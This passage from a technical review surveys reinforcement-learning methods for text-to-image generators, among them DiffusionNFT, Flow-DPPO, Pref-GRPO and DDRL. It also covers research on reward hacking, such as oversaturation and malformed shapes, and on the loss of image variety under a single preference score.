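$$\mathcal{L} = r\,\lVert v^+ - v \rVert^2 + (1-r)\,\lVert v^- - v \rVert^2, \qquad v^{\pm} = v_{\text{old}} \pm \gamma\,(v_\theta - v_{\text{old}})$$

Here $v$ is the true velocity for that image and noise, $v_{\text{old}}$ is the prediction of the generator that made the images, and $\gamma$ is a constant. The velocity $v^-$ is the reflection of $v^+$ across $v_{\text{old}}$. When an image is bad, training fits $v^-$ to $v$, which pushes the real prediction the opposite way.

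For a single noisy image, the loss is lowest when

$$v_\theta = v_{\text{old}} + \frac{2r-1}{\gamma}\,(v - v_{\text{old}})$$

Training moves the prediction toward an image with $r=1$ and away from one with $r=0$ by the same amount, while an average image leaves it unchanged. If a score one point from the average is enough to reach either limit, the four images in the earlier example have $2r-1$ equal to −1, −0.5, 0 and 1. The last value would be 1.5 without the cap.

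The method never needs the probability of a step, so it can use any sampler, including fast ones that add no noise. Zheng and colleagues also trained without classifier-free guidance, so neither training nor sampling needs the extra prediction without the prompt. They report reaching a given reward 3 to 25 times faster than Flow-GRPO. On GenEval, the score rose from 0.24 to 0.98 in about 1,000 iterations, while Flow-GRPO needed more than 5,000 to reach 0.95. The initial score was low because guidance was off; the same starting model scores 0.63 with guidance.

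Removing the term for bad images made the rewards collapse almost instantly, which is further evidence that rejected images are useful. The size of the effect must depend on the method, though, because Liu and colleagues' supervised fine-tuning also used only the best images and still improved steadily, if slowly.

Several later methods use the same idea. In *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models via Velocity Matching*, Choi, Guo and colleagues (2026) show that DiffusionNFT, RAM and AWM amount to the ordinary velocity loss with positive or negative weights, plus a term that keeps the network near an earlier version of itself. They suggest these methods are faster than Flow-GRPO because the velocity loss trains the network toward the finished picture, while Flow-GRPO trains each step toward the noisy image the sampler happened to reach next, which may lie off the direct route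 to that picture.

*A Survey of Flow Matching in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists AWM as matching Flow-GRPO on all three tasks 8 to 24 times faster. These figures measure how quickly an automatic score rises, not whether people like the images sooner.

### Exploring without added noise

He, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Neighbor GRPO*, keep the comparison of denoising paths but make the variation at the start. They take one starting noise $\epsilon^*$ and create a group of close neighbors:

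$$\epsilon^{(i)} = \sqrt{1-\sigma^2}\;\epsilon^* + \sigma\,\delta^{(i)}$$

Each $\delta^{(i)}$ is independent noise, and $\sigma$ sets how far apart the neighbors are. The square root keeps the overall noise level at 1. The ordinary noiseless sampler then turns each neighbor into an image.

These paths have no probabilities, so He and colleagues assign them artificial ones, which are used only in training and not when the model generates images for users. At each step, they pick one path as an anchor and treat it as if it could jump to any of the others, with nearby paths more likely than distant ones. Training makes jumps to high-scoring paths more likely, which moves the anchor closer to them, and jumps to low-scoring paths less likely, which moves it away.

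He et al. argue that Flow-GRPO was already doing much the same thing. The log-probability of a Gaussian step is a negative squared distance, so raising it for a good sample pulls the noiseless prediction toward that sample. The new method needs one training pass for the whole group instead of one per image, which reduces that part of the computation by up to a factor of 12 for a group of 12. In practice, they use a few anchors per group because a single anchor gives a rougher estimate of the gradient.

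### Credit for individual steps

Like DDPO, Flow-GRPO gives every step of a path the same credit, even a step that made a mistake a later step corrected. In *Stepwise Credit Assignment for GRPO on Flow-Matching Models*, Savani, Kveton and colleagues (2026) estimate what each step contributed. At every step, they predict the finished image from the current noisy one, score the prediction, and use the change in score as that step's reward.

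Suppose the predicted picture scores 21 at first, 20 after the next step and 23 at the end. Flow-GRPO would reinforce both steps if 23 is above the group's average. The new method gives the first step a reward of −1 and the second a reward of 3, then compares these with the rewards for steps of other images in the group. Each image's rewards add up to the difference between its last score and its first, so increasing them still improves the final picture.

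This depends on accurately scoring an unfinished picture, which ImageReward could not do early in a 40-step run. Savani and colleagues use five quick denoising steps to get a clearer prediction of the finished picture. With three or fewer steps, the estimates were too noisy to train on well. The score changed most at the start of the path, where the composition takes shape.

Their method learned faster than Flow-GRPO in all four of their settings and reached a higher final reward in three, even counting the time for the extra predictions. The finished models differed little. Those trained on PickScore with guidance scored 0.71 on GenEval, compared with 0.68 for Flow-GRPO, and without guidance both methods scored 0.60. TempFlow-GRPO more simply weights the steps by a fixed schedule. The survey reports that it reached 0.97 on GenEval after 3,800 training steps, compared with 0.95 after 5,600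 for Flow-GRPO.

### Stability and speed in 2026

Clipping is supposed to stop an update once the generator has changed too much, but *Flow-DPPO* shows that it measures the change badly. Let $u$ be the distance between the new and old centers of a step, divided by the size of the added noise. The logarithm of the probability ratio is then

$$\log w = u\,\zeta - \frac{u^2}{2}$$

where $\zeta$ is a random number, typically around 1 in size, that depends on the noise the sampler happened to draw. The true divergence is $u^2/2$. If $u$ is 0.01, the divergence is 0.00005, while the random term is typically about 0.01, or 200 times larger. Whether clipping stops an update is therefore mostly luck.

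Flow-DPPO computes the divergence exactly, which takes almost no extra compute because the two predictions are already available. It blocks an update only if the divergence exceeds a threshold and the update would move the generator further from its old version. Training collapsed when updates back toward the old version were also blocked.

Flow-DPPO outperformed Flow-GRPO on GenEval2, a harder version of GenEval, when models were trained on several rewards together. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium scored 48.1 with Flow-DPPO and 39.9 with Flow-GRPO, and a FLUX.2 model with 9 billion parameters scored 57.7 and 46.8, respectively. With Flow-DPPO, both generators also had higher PickScores on prompts unlike those in training and stayed closer to their original models. Models trained with Flow-DPPO could keep improving when each batch of images was used twice, while those trained with Flow-GRPO leveled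 off or got worse.

Luo's November 2026 work addresses an instability in DiffusionNFT and related methods. Subtracting the average reward doesn't change a policy gradient on average. The same is true of a weighted velocity loss only if the network's prediction equals the average velocity of the images in the batch. Guidance breaks that condition because it makes the sampler produce images that the network's own prediction would not have produced. Subtracting the average reward then steadily pushes the network in a direction unrelated to quality.

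Luo's remedy is to train a small second adapter on the sampled images, so that it learns their average velocity, and to measure each image against that average instead of the generator's own prediction. On PickScore, with guidance on during training, this method reached 24.08, compared with 22.80 for AWM and 22.75 for DiffusionNFT. With guidance off, as DiffusionNFT is meant to be run, the lead was smaller, with 24.06 against 23.94 for AWM and 23.89 for DiffusionNFT. When trained on the GenEval2 reward alone, Luo's method reached a score of 0.75 nearly three times faster than the competing methods and continued to 0.87 without collapsing.

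## Janus-Pro: rising scores and malformed images

The faster a method raises its reward, the sooner a generator reaches the point where higher scores no longer mean better pictures. Hong, Kao and colleagues studied this problem in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (January 2026). They trained one generator with several rewards in turn and tracked eight scores throughout. Whichever reward they used, the pictures still had malformed limbs and merged objects.

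### One generator, four rewards

The generator, DeepSeek's Janus-Pro, builds a picture as a sequence of tokens, each standing for a small patch, rather than starting from noise. A decoder then turns the finished sequence into pixels. The network outputs a probability for every token it picks, and multiplying these gives the probability of the whole sequence. Training therefore needs neither DDPO's record of denoising steps nor the noise that Flow-GRPO adds.

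Hong and colleagues trained the version with 1 billion parameters for about 3,000 steps per reward, then repeated the experiments on a version with 7 billion. They used four rewards:

- HPSv2, the preference scorer.
- Grounding DINO, an object detector that looks for the things the prompt names.
- A VLM that another team had fine-tuned to judge whether an image matches its prompt.
- HPSv2 and the detector together.

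Each run tracked eight scores, including all three training rewards, so it also showed how the rewards it wasn't training on changed. The other five were PickScore, the LAION aesthetic score, DeQA, UnifiedReward and VQAScore, which measures how well an image matches its prompt.

Each run mostly raised its own reward and closely related scores. Training on HPSv2 raised HPSv2 and the aesthetic score but lowered both measures of whether the right objects were present. Training on the detector or the VLM scorer raised those two measures but lowered HPSv2, the aesthetic score and DeQA. PickScore, VQAScore and UnifiedReward did not rise consistently under any reward. The combined reward gave steadier, more moderate gains. The team plotted the HPSv2 run only up to step 1,200 because its scores collapsed soon afterward.

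The pictures changed in ways that fit the scores. HPSv2 led to vivid backgrounds and saturated colors, which remained when the detector was added. The detector and the VLM scorer led to simple scenes with one object in the middle, where an object is easiest to find.

The malformed shapes appeared with every reward. They included tennis rackets bent in impossible ways, doubled limbs and outlines, and, in one picture, a human body with a bear's head.

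### The 202-pair test

To find out why no reward had removed these defects, the team collected 202 pairs of images. Both images in a pair came from the same prompt, and people had judged one clean and the other to have a visible structural flaw. The table shows how often each scorer gave the clean image the higher score. A tie counts as half correct in the accuracy figures.

| Scorer | Clean image higher | Tie | Flawed image higher | Accuracy |
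|---|---|---|---|---|
| HPSv2 | 108 | 0 | 94 | 53% |
| LAION aesthetic score | 84 | 0 | 118 | 42% |
| ImageReward | 133 | 7 | 62 | 68% |
| DeQA | 104 | 0 | 98 | 51% |
| Object detector | 46 | 143 | 13 | 58% |
| VLM scorer | 39 | 149 | 14 | 56% |
| UnifiedReward | 86 | 92 | 24 | 65% |
| ArtifactReward | 161 | 2 | 39 | 80% |

With 202 pairs, random guessing would score between 43% and 57% about 95% of the time. HPSv2 and DeQA are within that range, but the aesthetic score is below it, so it tended to favor the flawed picture on these images.

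The detector and the VLM scorer are about as accurate as HPSv2, but for a different reason. They gave both images the same score in more than 70% of the pairs, but when their scores differed, they ranked the images correctly about three times in four. Once a detector finds a handbag and a toaster, its score stays the same however strange the handbag looks.

A scorer near chance can't discourage a flaw, even if it's good at judging everything else. Suppose a share $p$ of the original generator's images are flawed. The ideal solution of the KL-penalized objective multiplies each image's probability by $e^{r/\beta}$, so the new share $p'$ satisfies

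$$\frac{p'}{1-p'} = \frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{\mathbb{E}\big[e^{r/\beta}\mid \text{flawed}\big]}{\mathbb{E}\big[e^{r/\beta}\mid \text{clean}\big]}$$

If flawed and clean images have the same distribution of scores, the last fraction is 1 and the share of flawed images doesn't change, no matter how far the average score rises. If flaws come with something that raises the score, such as a busier picture, the share goes up. For example, if every flawed image scores 0.1 higher than a comparable clean one and $\beta = 0.05$, the odds of a flaw rise by a factor of $e^2$, or about 7.

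The two images in a pair differ in more than the flaw, so the 53% doesn't reflect only HPSv2's sensitivity to flaws. HPSv2 may lower its score slightly for a bent racket but give more weight to the colors. The effect on training is much the same as if it had missed the bent racket entirely.

### ArtifactReward

The remedy in the last row of the table is a question put to an off-the-shelf VLM, Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The VLM looks at an image and answers whether it contains unrealistic artifacts. The reward is the probability of "no" as a share of the two possible answers:

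$$R = \frac{p_{\text{no}}}{p_{\text{yes}} + p_{\text{no}}}$$

Hong and colleagues improved the wording of the question given to the VLM, without retraining the model, using about 200 generated images labeled as clean or flawed. They began with "Is there any artifacts in the image that look not realistic?" In each round, a program collected images the VLM misjudged with the current wording, used a language model to suggest reasons for the errors and write revisions, and kept the versions that made the correct answers most probable. One finished question lists things to check, such as irregular lighting and blending errors, and includes an instruction to disregard deliberate style and surrealism.

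The paper doesn't state whether the 202 test pairs are separate from the images used to refine the question, so the 80% may be too high. The flawed image still scored higher in 39 pairs, and a generator trained long enough could exploit whatever those pairs have in common.

The team then added ArtifactReward to each of the existing rewards. The table gives results on WISE, a benchmark whose prompts require knowledge of the world (for example, a request for the traditional food of the Mid-Autumn Festival should produce mooncakes). GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, graded the images.

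| Training reward | Realism, 1B | Aesthetics, 1B | Realism, 7B | Aesthetics, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.36 | 0.38 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| HPSv2 | 0.45 | 0.61 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| HPSv2 + ArtifactReward | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.66 | 0.58 |
| Detector | 0.41 | 0.44 | 0.52 | 0.54 |
| Detector + ArtifactReward | 0.56 | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.55 |
| HPSv2 + detector | 0.48 | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.68 |
| HPSv2 + detector + ArtifactReward | 0.58 | 0.52 | 0.65 | 0.59 |

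Realism rose in every case. Aesthetics fell whenever HPSv2 was part of the reward and rose at least slightly when the detector was the only reward. Hong and colleagues attribute the drop to less exaggerated color. If they're right, GPT-4o's aesthetic grades share some of HPSv2's bias, which is awkward because they evaluated their trained models only with automatic graders.

### Did the rewards make the pictures worse?

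The paper calls its findings "a clear and pervasive reward hacking". Its definition requires that performance on the true objective get worse, and the small model's results don't fit that well. Training on HPSv2 alone raised realism from 0.36 to 0.45. It also raised the grade for consistency with the prompt from 0.24 to 0.30, even though the detector and the VLM scorer had recorded a decline. (The graded images presumably come from before the collapse.)

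The verdict fits the larger model better, since HPSv2 lowered its realism from 0.55 to 0.47 and its consistency from 0.43 to 0.42. Hong and colleagues describe the two models' results as similar, which is true of ArtifactReward's benefit but not of HPSv2's effect on realism. A likely explanation is that the small model's pictures were poor enough that training with even a biased scorer improved them, while the larger model's pictures were already free of the faults HPSv2 can detect, so more of its training went into changing color.

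The malformed limbs also look more like an old defect that training failed to correct than a way the generator learned to raise its reward. When the small model was trained on HPSv2, its score on EvalAlign, a separate benchmark of faithfulness to reality, stayed at about 0.76. Adding ArtifactReward raised that score to 0.93. The saturated colors are a clearer case of reward hacking, since the saturation increased as the HPSv2 score rose.

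### Pref-GRPO: win rates instead of scores

The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) attributes failures like these partly to scorers that miss local distortions and partly to GRPO's normalization, which can magnify tiny gaps between scores. *Pref-GRPO* calls these magnified gaps an "illusory advantage" and blames them for reward hacking.

The proposed method has a VLM judge compare every pair of images in a group. An image's reward is its win rate, the share of its comparisons that it wins:

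$$w_i = \frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j\neq i} \mathbb{1}(x_i \succ x_j)$$

Here $G$ is the number of images and $\mathbb{1}(x_i \succ x_j)$ is 1 if the judge picks image $i$ over image $j$, and 0 otherwise. GRPO then normalizes the win rates as usual.

The researchers trained FLUX.1-dev and tested it on 600 prompts of their own, using Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to check whether each image met the prompt's requirements. Before this training, the model scored 61.3. Training on HPSv2 lowered the score to 58.8, while training on UnifiedReward raised it to 63.6 but made the pictures unnaturally dark. Pref-GRPO reached 69.5 without the darkening, and still reached 67.9 when the researchers reversed a random 10% of the judge's choices.

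Another run separates the effect of win rates from that of the new judge. The team kept UnifiedReward's scores but converted them to win rates by checking which image in each pair scored higher. This greatly reduced the darkening but raised the benchmark score by only 0.7 points. The other 5.1 points came from using a judge that compares images directly.

This run supports using win rates, but it doesn't fit easily with the explanation that ordinary normalization magnifies tiny score gaps, because win rates magnify them too. If eight images are ranked without contradictions, their win rates are always 0, 1/7, 2/7 and so on up to 1, so the best image has an advantage of 1.53 whether it leads by a little or a lot. Win rates do remove the extra reward for an extreme score. Under ordinary normalization, one outlier among eight can have an advantage of up to 2.65. Such outliers may have caused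 the darkening.

Comparing pairs also takes more computation. With groups of eight, each training step needed 112 calls to the judge instead of 32, and scoring took 7 seconds instead of 3. With groups of 16, each step needed 480 calls instead of 64.

The evidence on image quality consists of higher UnifiedReward, PickScore, ImageReward and aesthetic scores. Of these, the aesthetic score tended to be higher for the flawed image in the 202-pair test. No people voted on the trained generator's images, but five annotators checked Gemini's verdicts on 400 items, and the verdicts matched the annotators' majority 83% of the time.

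### Giving large gaps more weight

Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Power Reinforcement Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models with Super-Linear Advantage Shaping*, keep the scores and change how they become advantages. They drop the division by the group's standard deviation, then raise each gap to a power:

$$\tilde A_i = \mathrm{sign}(\Delta r_i)\,|\Delta r_i|^{1+\gamma}$$

where $\Delta r_i$ is the image's score minus the group average and $\gamma$ is a positive constant. Take one group with scores of 0.36, 0.37, 0.38 and 0.39, and another with 0.366, 0.367, 0.368 and 0.369. Standard GRPO gives both the same advantages. Without the division, the best image in the first group has 10 times the advantage of the best in the second, and with $\gamma = 1$ it has 100 times. A final division by the standard deviation of the whole batch keeps the updates a manageable size.

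The power comes from changing what an update costs. Let $\pi$ be an image's current probability, $\delta$ the change in it, and $A$ the advantage. Training picks the changes that maximize the total of

$$A\,\delta - \frac{\delta^2}{2\eta\,|A|^{\gamma}\,\pi}$$

where $\eta$ sets the overall step size. Setting the derivative to zero gives $\delta = \eta\,\pi\,|A|^{\gamma}A$. With $\gamma = 0$, this is the ordinary rule, in which the change is proportional to the advantage. A larger $\gamma$ makes it cheaper to change the probability of images with large advantages.

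Sun and colleagues compared this method with DanceGRPO, another 2025 adaptation of GRPO to image generators, using HPSv2.1 and CLIP as rewards. On FLUX.1-dev, DanceGRPO lowered the GenEval score from 0.66 to 0.54, while the new method raised it only slightly, to 0.67, and lowered the counting score from 0.74 to 0.64. On long prompts from another benchmark, the model trained with the new method scored 68.3, compared with 69.2 for the original. The team suspects this is because the training prompts were mostly short.

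The main results again come from automatic benchmarks rather than human votes. The method also assumes that large gaps are trustworthy, which holds for random error but not for bias. If HPSv2 consistently overrates saturated pictures, a very saturated one will score well above its group's average, and raising that gap to a power will reinforce the picture more.

### A target for each prompt

Excellent images of different subjects, such as a country road and a chess-playing bear, may have different reward scores. Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment*, argue that reward hacking begins when training pushes the scores of a prompt's images above the highest score a good image of that subject can have.

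The method estimates this limit for every prompt. Before training, the generator makes 50 images for a prompt, and four reward models score them. One image dominates another if it scores at least as high on every reward and higher on at least one. Suppose three images score (8, 5), (6, 7) and (5, 4) on two rewards. The first two both dominate the third, but neither dominates the other, so they form the Pareto frontier, the set of images that no other image dominates.

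During training, the program matches the scores of newly generated, dominated images to points on the frontier. It uses optimal transport, which finds the cheapest way to turn one set of points into another:

$$\min_{T} \sum_{i,j} T_{ij}\,\lVert R(x_i) - R(y_j) \rVert^2$$

$R(x_i)$ is the list of scores for new image $i$, $R(y_j)$ is a point on the frontier, and $T_{ij}$ is the share of image $i$ assigned to that point. The generator trains to shorten these distances by backpropagating through its last two sampling steps, as in DRaFT. Actual images have reached the target scores, so the loss doesn't push the generator beyond what it has shown it can do. In a later stage, the targets come from the best of the current generator's images, so the target scores can rise.

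Ba and colleagues blame earlier methods for subtracting the reward from a single constant, used as the target for all prompts. But the constant has no effect on training in the loss as they write it, because its gradient is zero. A more plausible cause is that the earlier methods have no stopping point, whereas Ba and colleagues' method has one.

The per-prompt targets weren't enough to prevent collapse, so the team also had GPT-4o inspect sample images every 100 steps for signs of it. At step 200, with the targets in place, GPT-4o reported the saturation and vertical stripes typical of collapse under HPSv2, and the program removed that reward and returned to an earlier checkpoint. At step 600 it removed CLIP, where collapse produces pixelated texture and lost detail. The two remaining rewards, ICT and HP, both came from the team's earlier work.

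The team also found that each reward collapsed in much the same way under different training methods. It used Stable Diffusion 3.5 Turbo, which works quite differently from Janus-Pro, yet HPSv2 led to oversaturation in both. The form reward hacking takes evidently depends more on the scorer than on the generator.

In this study, unlike the work on Pref-GRPO and advantage shaping, people judged the final images. Ten annotators compared images for 300 prompts. They preferred the new method to the original generator 76% of the time, and to a generator trained on a weighted sum of all four rewards 80% of the time. They preferred it to training on HP alone only 61% of the time, so choosing a good scorer probably accounts for much of the gain. The new images matched the prompt better than the original generator's only 44% of the time, as measured by CLIP. Like DRaFT, the method works only with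 scorers that have gradients.

### A veto on known defects

Cho-Jui Hsieh, a coauthor of the Janus-Pro study, later worked on a larger system at Arena, a company that ranks models on public leaderboards by users' votes. In *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*, Ban, Hsu and colleagues (2026) trained a preference scorer on about 5 million of those votes, more than 30 times the number of comparisons used for ImageReward. When they trained FLUX.2-dev on this scorer alone, the score kept rising while image quality leveled off and then declined. The same happened with PickScore.

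They therefore had a VLM check for defects that earlier runs had produced. Some checks, such as the one for garbled text that the prompt didn't request, need only one image. Others compare the image with one from the original generator. If the prompt asks for a cartoon, for example, the VLM judges whether training has made the result more photorealistic. Each check applies only to prompts where the change would be a fault.

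Hong and colleagues had added ArtifactReward to the other rewards, which means that a generator can earn points by satisfying the VLM. Ban and colleagues use their checks as a veto instead:

$$\bar z = z - v\,\max(z, 0)$$

Here $z$ is the normalized preference score, and $v$ is 1 if any check finds a defect and 0 otherwise. A flagged image with a score of 1.6 drops to 0, and one with −0.5 stays at −0.5. A clean image gets no bonus, so the checks add no new score to exploit. The full reward also includes a checklist of what the prompt requires and, for strict prompts, another of what the image shouldn't contain.

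In blind votes on the leaderboard, the trained FLUX.2-dev scored 1202 and the original scored 1133. That 69-point gap corresponds to the trained model winning about 60% of direct comparisons. Ideogram-4, which was stronger before training, gained about 20 points, which corresponds to winning roughly 53% of comparisons with its original version.

This is better evidence than scores from automatic graders, but it measures the effect of the whole recipe rather than the veto alone. The votes used to train the scorer and those used to rank the finished models came from the same website, so the gain may be smaller with a different audience. The checks also cover only defects that somebody has already noticed.

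## One score for many tastes: lost variety and averaged disagreement

A generator can avoid every visible defect and still serve people badly. It may make nearly the same picture every time, because training favors whatever scores highest, and this can happen even when the scorer is perfectly accurate. It may also make pictures that only some people like, because a single score fitted to everyone's choices doesn't record who disagreed.

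### Three styles, one winner

Suppose a generator produces a photograph, a painting or a cartoon for a given prompt, each a third of the time. A reward model scores the photographs 6.2, the paintings 6.1 and the cartoons 6.0. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a gap of 0.1 means that only about 52 people in 100 prefer the higher-scoring picture.

Without a KL penalty, the highest possible average is 6.2, and the generator reaches it only by making photographs every time. With a penalty of strength $\beta$, the ideal share of each style is proportional to $e^{r/\beta}$:

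| $\beta$ | Photographs | Paintings | Cartoons | Effective number of styles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36.7% | 33.2% | 30.1% | 2.99 |
| 0.1 | 66.5% | 24.5% | 9.0% | 2.30 |
| 0.02 | 99.3% | 0.7% | under 0.01% | 1.04 |
| no penalty | 100% | 0% | 0% | 1 |

The last column is $\exp(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i)$, where $p_i$ is the share of style $i$. It equals 3 for an even split and 1 for a single style.

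The same thing happens within a style. *Elucidating Optimal Reward-Diversity Tradeoffs in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Jena, Taghibakhshi and colleagues, 2024) proves that a generator free to produce any distribution, and trained only to maximize its average score, ends up producing only the highest-scoring image for each prompt, or a mix of images if several tie for the highest score. Any lower-scoring image would reduce the average. The proof also explains why Clark and colleagues couldn't prevent collapse by randomly disabling 95% of the scorer's units. Averaged over the random choices, each image still has a fixed score, so training still favors whichever image scores highest.

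Jena and colleagues call this the inevitability of reward hacking and conclude that deficient rewards aren't the cause. They are right about the collapse in variety, but oversaturated colors and bent tennis rackets do depend on errors in the reward model.

### Where the variety goes

Barceló, Alcázar and Tobar (2024), in *Avoiding Mode Collapse in Diffusion Models Fine-Tuned with Reinforcement Learning*, measured the loss of variety in a generator that makes celebrity faces without prompts. They trained it with DDPO on the LAION aesthetic score and compared 2,142 images from each model. Their main measure, the Vendi score, works like the effective number of styles above but is calculated from the similarities between images, so near-duplicates count as one. Training raised the aesthetic score from 5.11 to 5.55 and cut the Vendi score from 10.34 to 4.55.

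To find which steps made the two models' images differ, one experiment started images with the trained model and switched to the original partway through. Most of the difference arose in the noisiest steps, which fix large features such as the structure of the face.

Their remedy, hierarchical reward fine-tuning (HRF), mostly leaves those early steps alone. It takes a finished picture, adds noise up to an intermediate point, and generates several new versions from there. DDPO trains only the remaining steps. Because the versions share their large features, training compares details instead of replacing one kind of face with another. HRF uses preset starting points. A variant, HRF-D, looks for the point where the reward improves most, with a deduction for moving away from the starting picture.

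| Generator | Aesthetic score | Vendi score | Inception score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 5.11 | 10.34 | 2.07 |
| DDPO | 5.55 | 4.55 | 1.58 |
| HRF | 5.18 | 9.89 | 2.04 |
| HRF-D | 5.41 | 9.59 | 1.91 |

(The Inception score combines variety with how recognizable the images are.) Barceló and colleagues describe the rewards as similar, which overstates HRF's result. HRF kept its variety largely by changing very little. HRF-D's result is stronger, with 68% of DDPO's gain in reward and 13% of DDPO's loss in the Vendi score. The evidence would be stronger still if they had also measured DDPO's variety when its reward passed 5.41.

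Jena and colleagues protect the early steps too, but at sampling time. They trained Stable Diffusion 1.4 and the larger Stable Diffusion XL with DRaFT, on PickScore and on HPSv2. Their method, annealed importance guidance, then mixes the predictions of the original and the trained model:

$$\hat\epsilon = \gamma(t)\,\epsilon_{\text{original}} + (1-\gamma(t))\,\epsilon_{\text{trained}}$$

The weight $\gamma$ falls from 1 at the start of sampling to 0 at the end, so the original model sets the layout of the picture and the trained model finishes it.

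To measure variety, the team made 50 images for each of 40 prompts and compared them with the original model's. One standard measure, the Fréchet Inception Distance, compares both the average and the spread of the images' features, so it counts a harmless shift in style as a loss. Another, recall, measures how much of the original's range the new images still cover. The team added a spectral distance that compares only the spread:

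$$\sum_i (\lambda_i - \lambda_i')^2$$

where $\lambda_i$ and $\lambda_i'$ are the variances of the two sets of images along their main directions of variation.

On models trained with PickScore, annealed guidance gave a better tradeoff between reward and variety than either a KL penalty or shrinking the adapters. The advantage was smaller with HPSv2. In a study that collected more than 1,500 votes from 36 people, participants preferred annealed guidance to plain DRaFT for both diversity and quality, but they didn't compare it with a model trained with a KL penalty.

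Annealed guidance also takes less compute to adjust than a KL penalty, because a user can choose the balance without retraining the model. Each KL setting required a new training run of 32 GPU-hours, and a setting that worked for one model could fail on the other. With a penalty weight of 10, Stable Diffusion XL made good pictures but Stable Diffusion 1.4 broke down. However, annealed guidance relies on the original model to lay out the scene, and it did little to improve how well pictures matched their prompts.

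Some of the lost variety comes from inefficient training, not from using one score for many tastes. *A Simple and Effective Reinforcement Learning Method for Text-to-Image Diffusion Fine-tuning* (2025) compares PPO with a method called LOOP, which generates several images for each prompt. With an aesthetic reward, PPO had the lowest diversity on each of four animal prompts. Generating more images per prompt raised both LOOP's reward and its diversity.

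### Paying the generator for variety

A KL penalty restrains the generator's denoising steps and protects variety only indirectly. Passaro, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Distribution-Based Regularization for Reward Fine-Tuning Diffusion and Flow Models*, add a term that depends on the whole group of images. One version uses DreamSim, a network that turns an image into a list of numbers $z(x)$ so that pictures people find similar get similar lists. Each image's reward becomes

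$$r(x) - \lambda\, z(x)\cdot \bar z$$

where $\bar z$ is the average list for the group and $\lambda$ sets the strength. An image loses points for resembling the others.

In the three-style example, suppose images of the same style have identical lists and the lists of different styles have nothing in common. The deduction is then $\lambda$ times the style's current share. With $\lambda = 1$ and $\beta = 0.02$, the shares settle at 43%, 33% and 24%, whereas the KL penalty alone gave 99.3% photographs.

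Passaro and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on object placement and written text. At equal reward, their method produced up to 29% more diversity than KL-penalized training. A version that compares the compressed images directly, without DreamSim, gained 9% on the object task and took 7% more training time. They didn't train on a beauty reward, where collapse into one style is a greater danger.

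Krea also rewards diversity in production, but a generator can earn that reward with bad pictures. *Traversing the Satisfaction-Diversity Frontier in Text-to-Image Diffusion* (2026) points out that when an objective adds quality and diversity together, enough diversity compensates for a drop in quality. One ugly outlier in a group of four may add enough diversity to offset its low quality. Setting a minimum quality score for every image would prevent this.

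*GARDO* (2025) combines a diversity bonus with a selective KL penalty. It applies the penalty mainly to images whose high scores look doubtful because a set of other reward models disagrees about them. The generator can then learn as fast as it would without a penalty, while doing better on scores it wasn't trained to raise.

### Putting images back into training

Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2025) argue in *Data-regularized Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models at Scale* that the usual KL penalty compares the generator being trained with the original on the wrong images, those the new generator makes. As training continues, these images become less like the ones the original learned from, so its predictions on them become unreliable. In one run with a strong penalty, the divergence leveled off but noisy textures still appeared.

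Their method, DDRL, measures the divergence in the other direction, on a set of images with distribution $q$:

$$\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p_\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim q}\left[\ln \frac{q(x)}{p_\theta(x)}\right]$$

For a diffusion model, minimizing this reversed divergence amounts to ordinary supervised training on those images. It also penalizes lost variety more heavily. If the three-style generator collapses entirely into photographs, the usual divergence is only $\ln 3$, about 1.1, whereas the reversed one grows without limit as paintings or cartoons disappear.

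On paper this makes no difference to the ideal solution. Ye and colleagues transform the rewards so that the optimum is again $q$ multiplied by $e^{r/\beta}$, which is just as concentrated as before. Their actual program leaves out the transformation. Ignoring how it normalizes rewards, the optimum then becomes

$$p_i = \frac{\beta\, q_i}{c - r_i}$$

with $c$ chosen so that the shares add up to one. For the three styles at $\beta = 0.02$, that gives 91%, 6% and 3%. The shortcut should therefore protect rare styles better than the full theory would.

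The main experiments used Nvidia's Cosmos video generators and about 9,600 blind comparisons by fifteen researchers. In one setting, the reward was the average of scores for visual quality, motion and match to the text. DanceGRPO raised this average from 0.408 to 0.715, while DDRL raised it only to 0.604. The researchers still preferred DDRL's videos to DanceGRPO's by 10.5 percentage points, and to the original model's by 22.9. DanceGRPO's average rose even though its score for matching the text fell by 16%.

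The team also trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium to write text in pictures. DDRL raised accuracy from 0.566 to 0.823, slightly less than Flow-GRPO's 0.845, but voters preferred its images to Flow-GRPO's by 22 points. Flow-GRPO's images had large, centered captions and simplified scenes.

Ye and colleagues infer variety from steady scores on other reward models, without measuring it directly. Those scores are good evidence against reward hacking but weak evidence about variety, because the models rate one image at a time. Without a KL penalty, Flow-GRPO's images converged on a single style while its quality scores held up.

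When DDRL uses real images, it puts target images back in the loss, as ReFL and the Pinterest experiment did, which complicates the claim that reinforcement learning needs no data. The optimum starts from $q$, so the generator learns the taste of whoever selected those images as well as the taste in the scorer. In a video test, DDRL combined curated fine-tuning and reinforcement learning in one stage. Applied directly to a pretrained model, it earned about the same reward as 20,000 iterations of supervised fine-tuning followed by DDRL.

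For the text-writing test, however, the original generator made all the target images before training began. This training is data-free in that nobody had to collect or select outside images, though it still imitates a fixed set of pictures. Its success suggests that the extra images help largely by preserving abilities the generator already had.

### A 60–40 split

Suppose 60% of people always prefer a painting of some scene and 40% always prefer a photograph. A Bradley–Terry scorer trained on their pooled choices scores the painting 0.405 higher than the photograph, just as it would if everyone were nearly indifferent and picked the painting six times out of ten.

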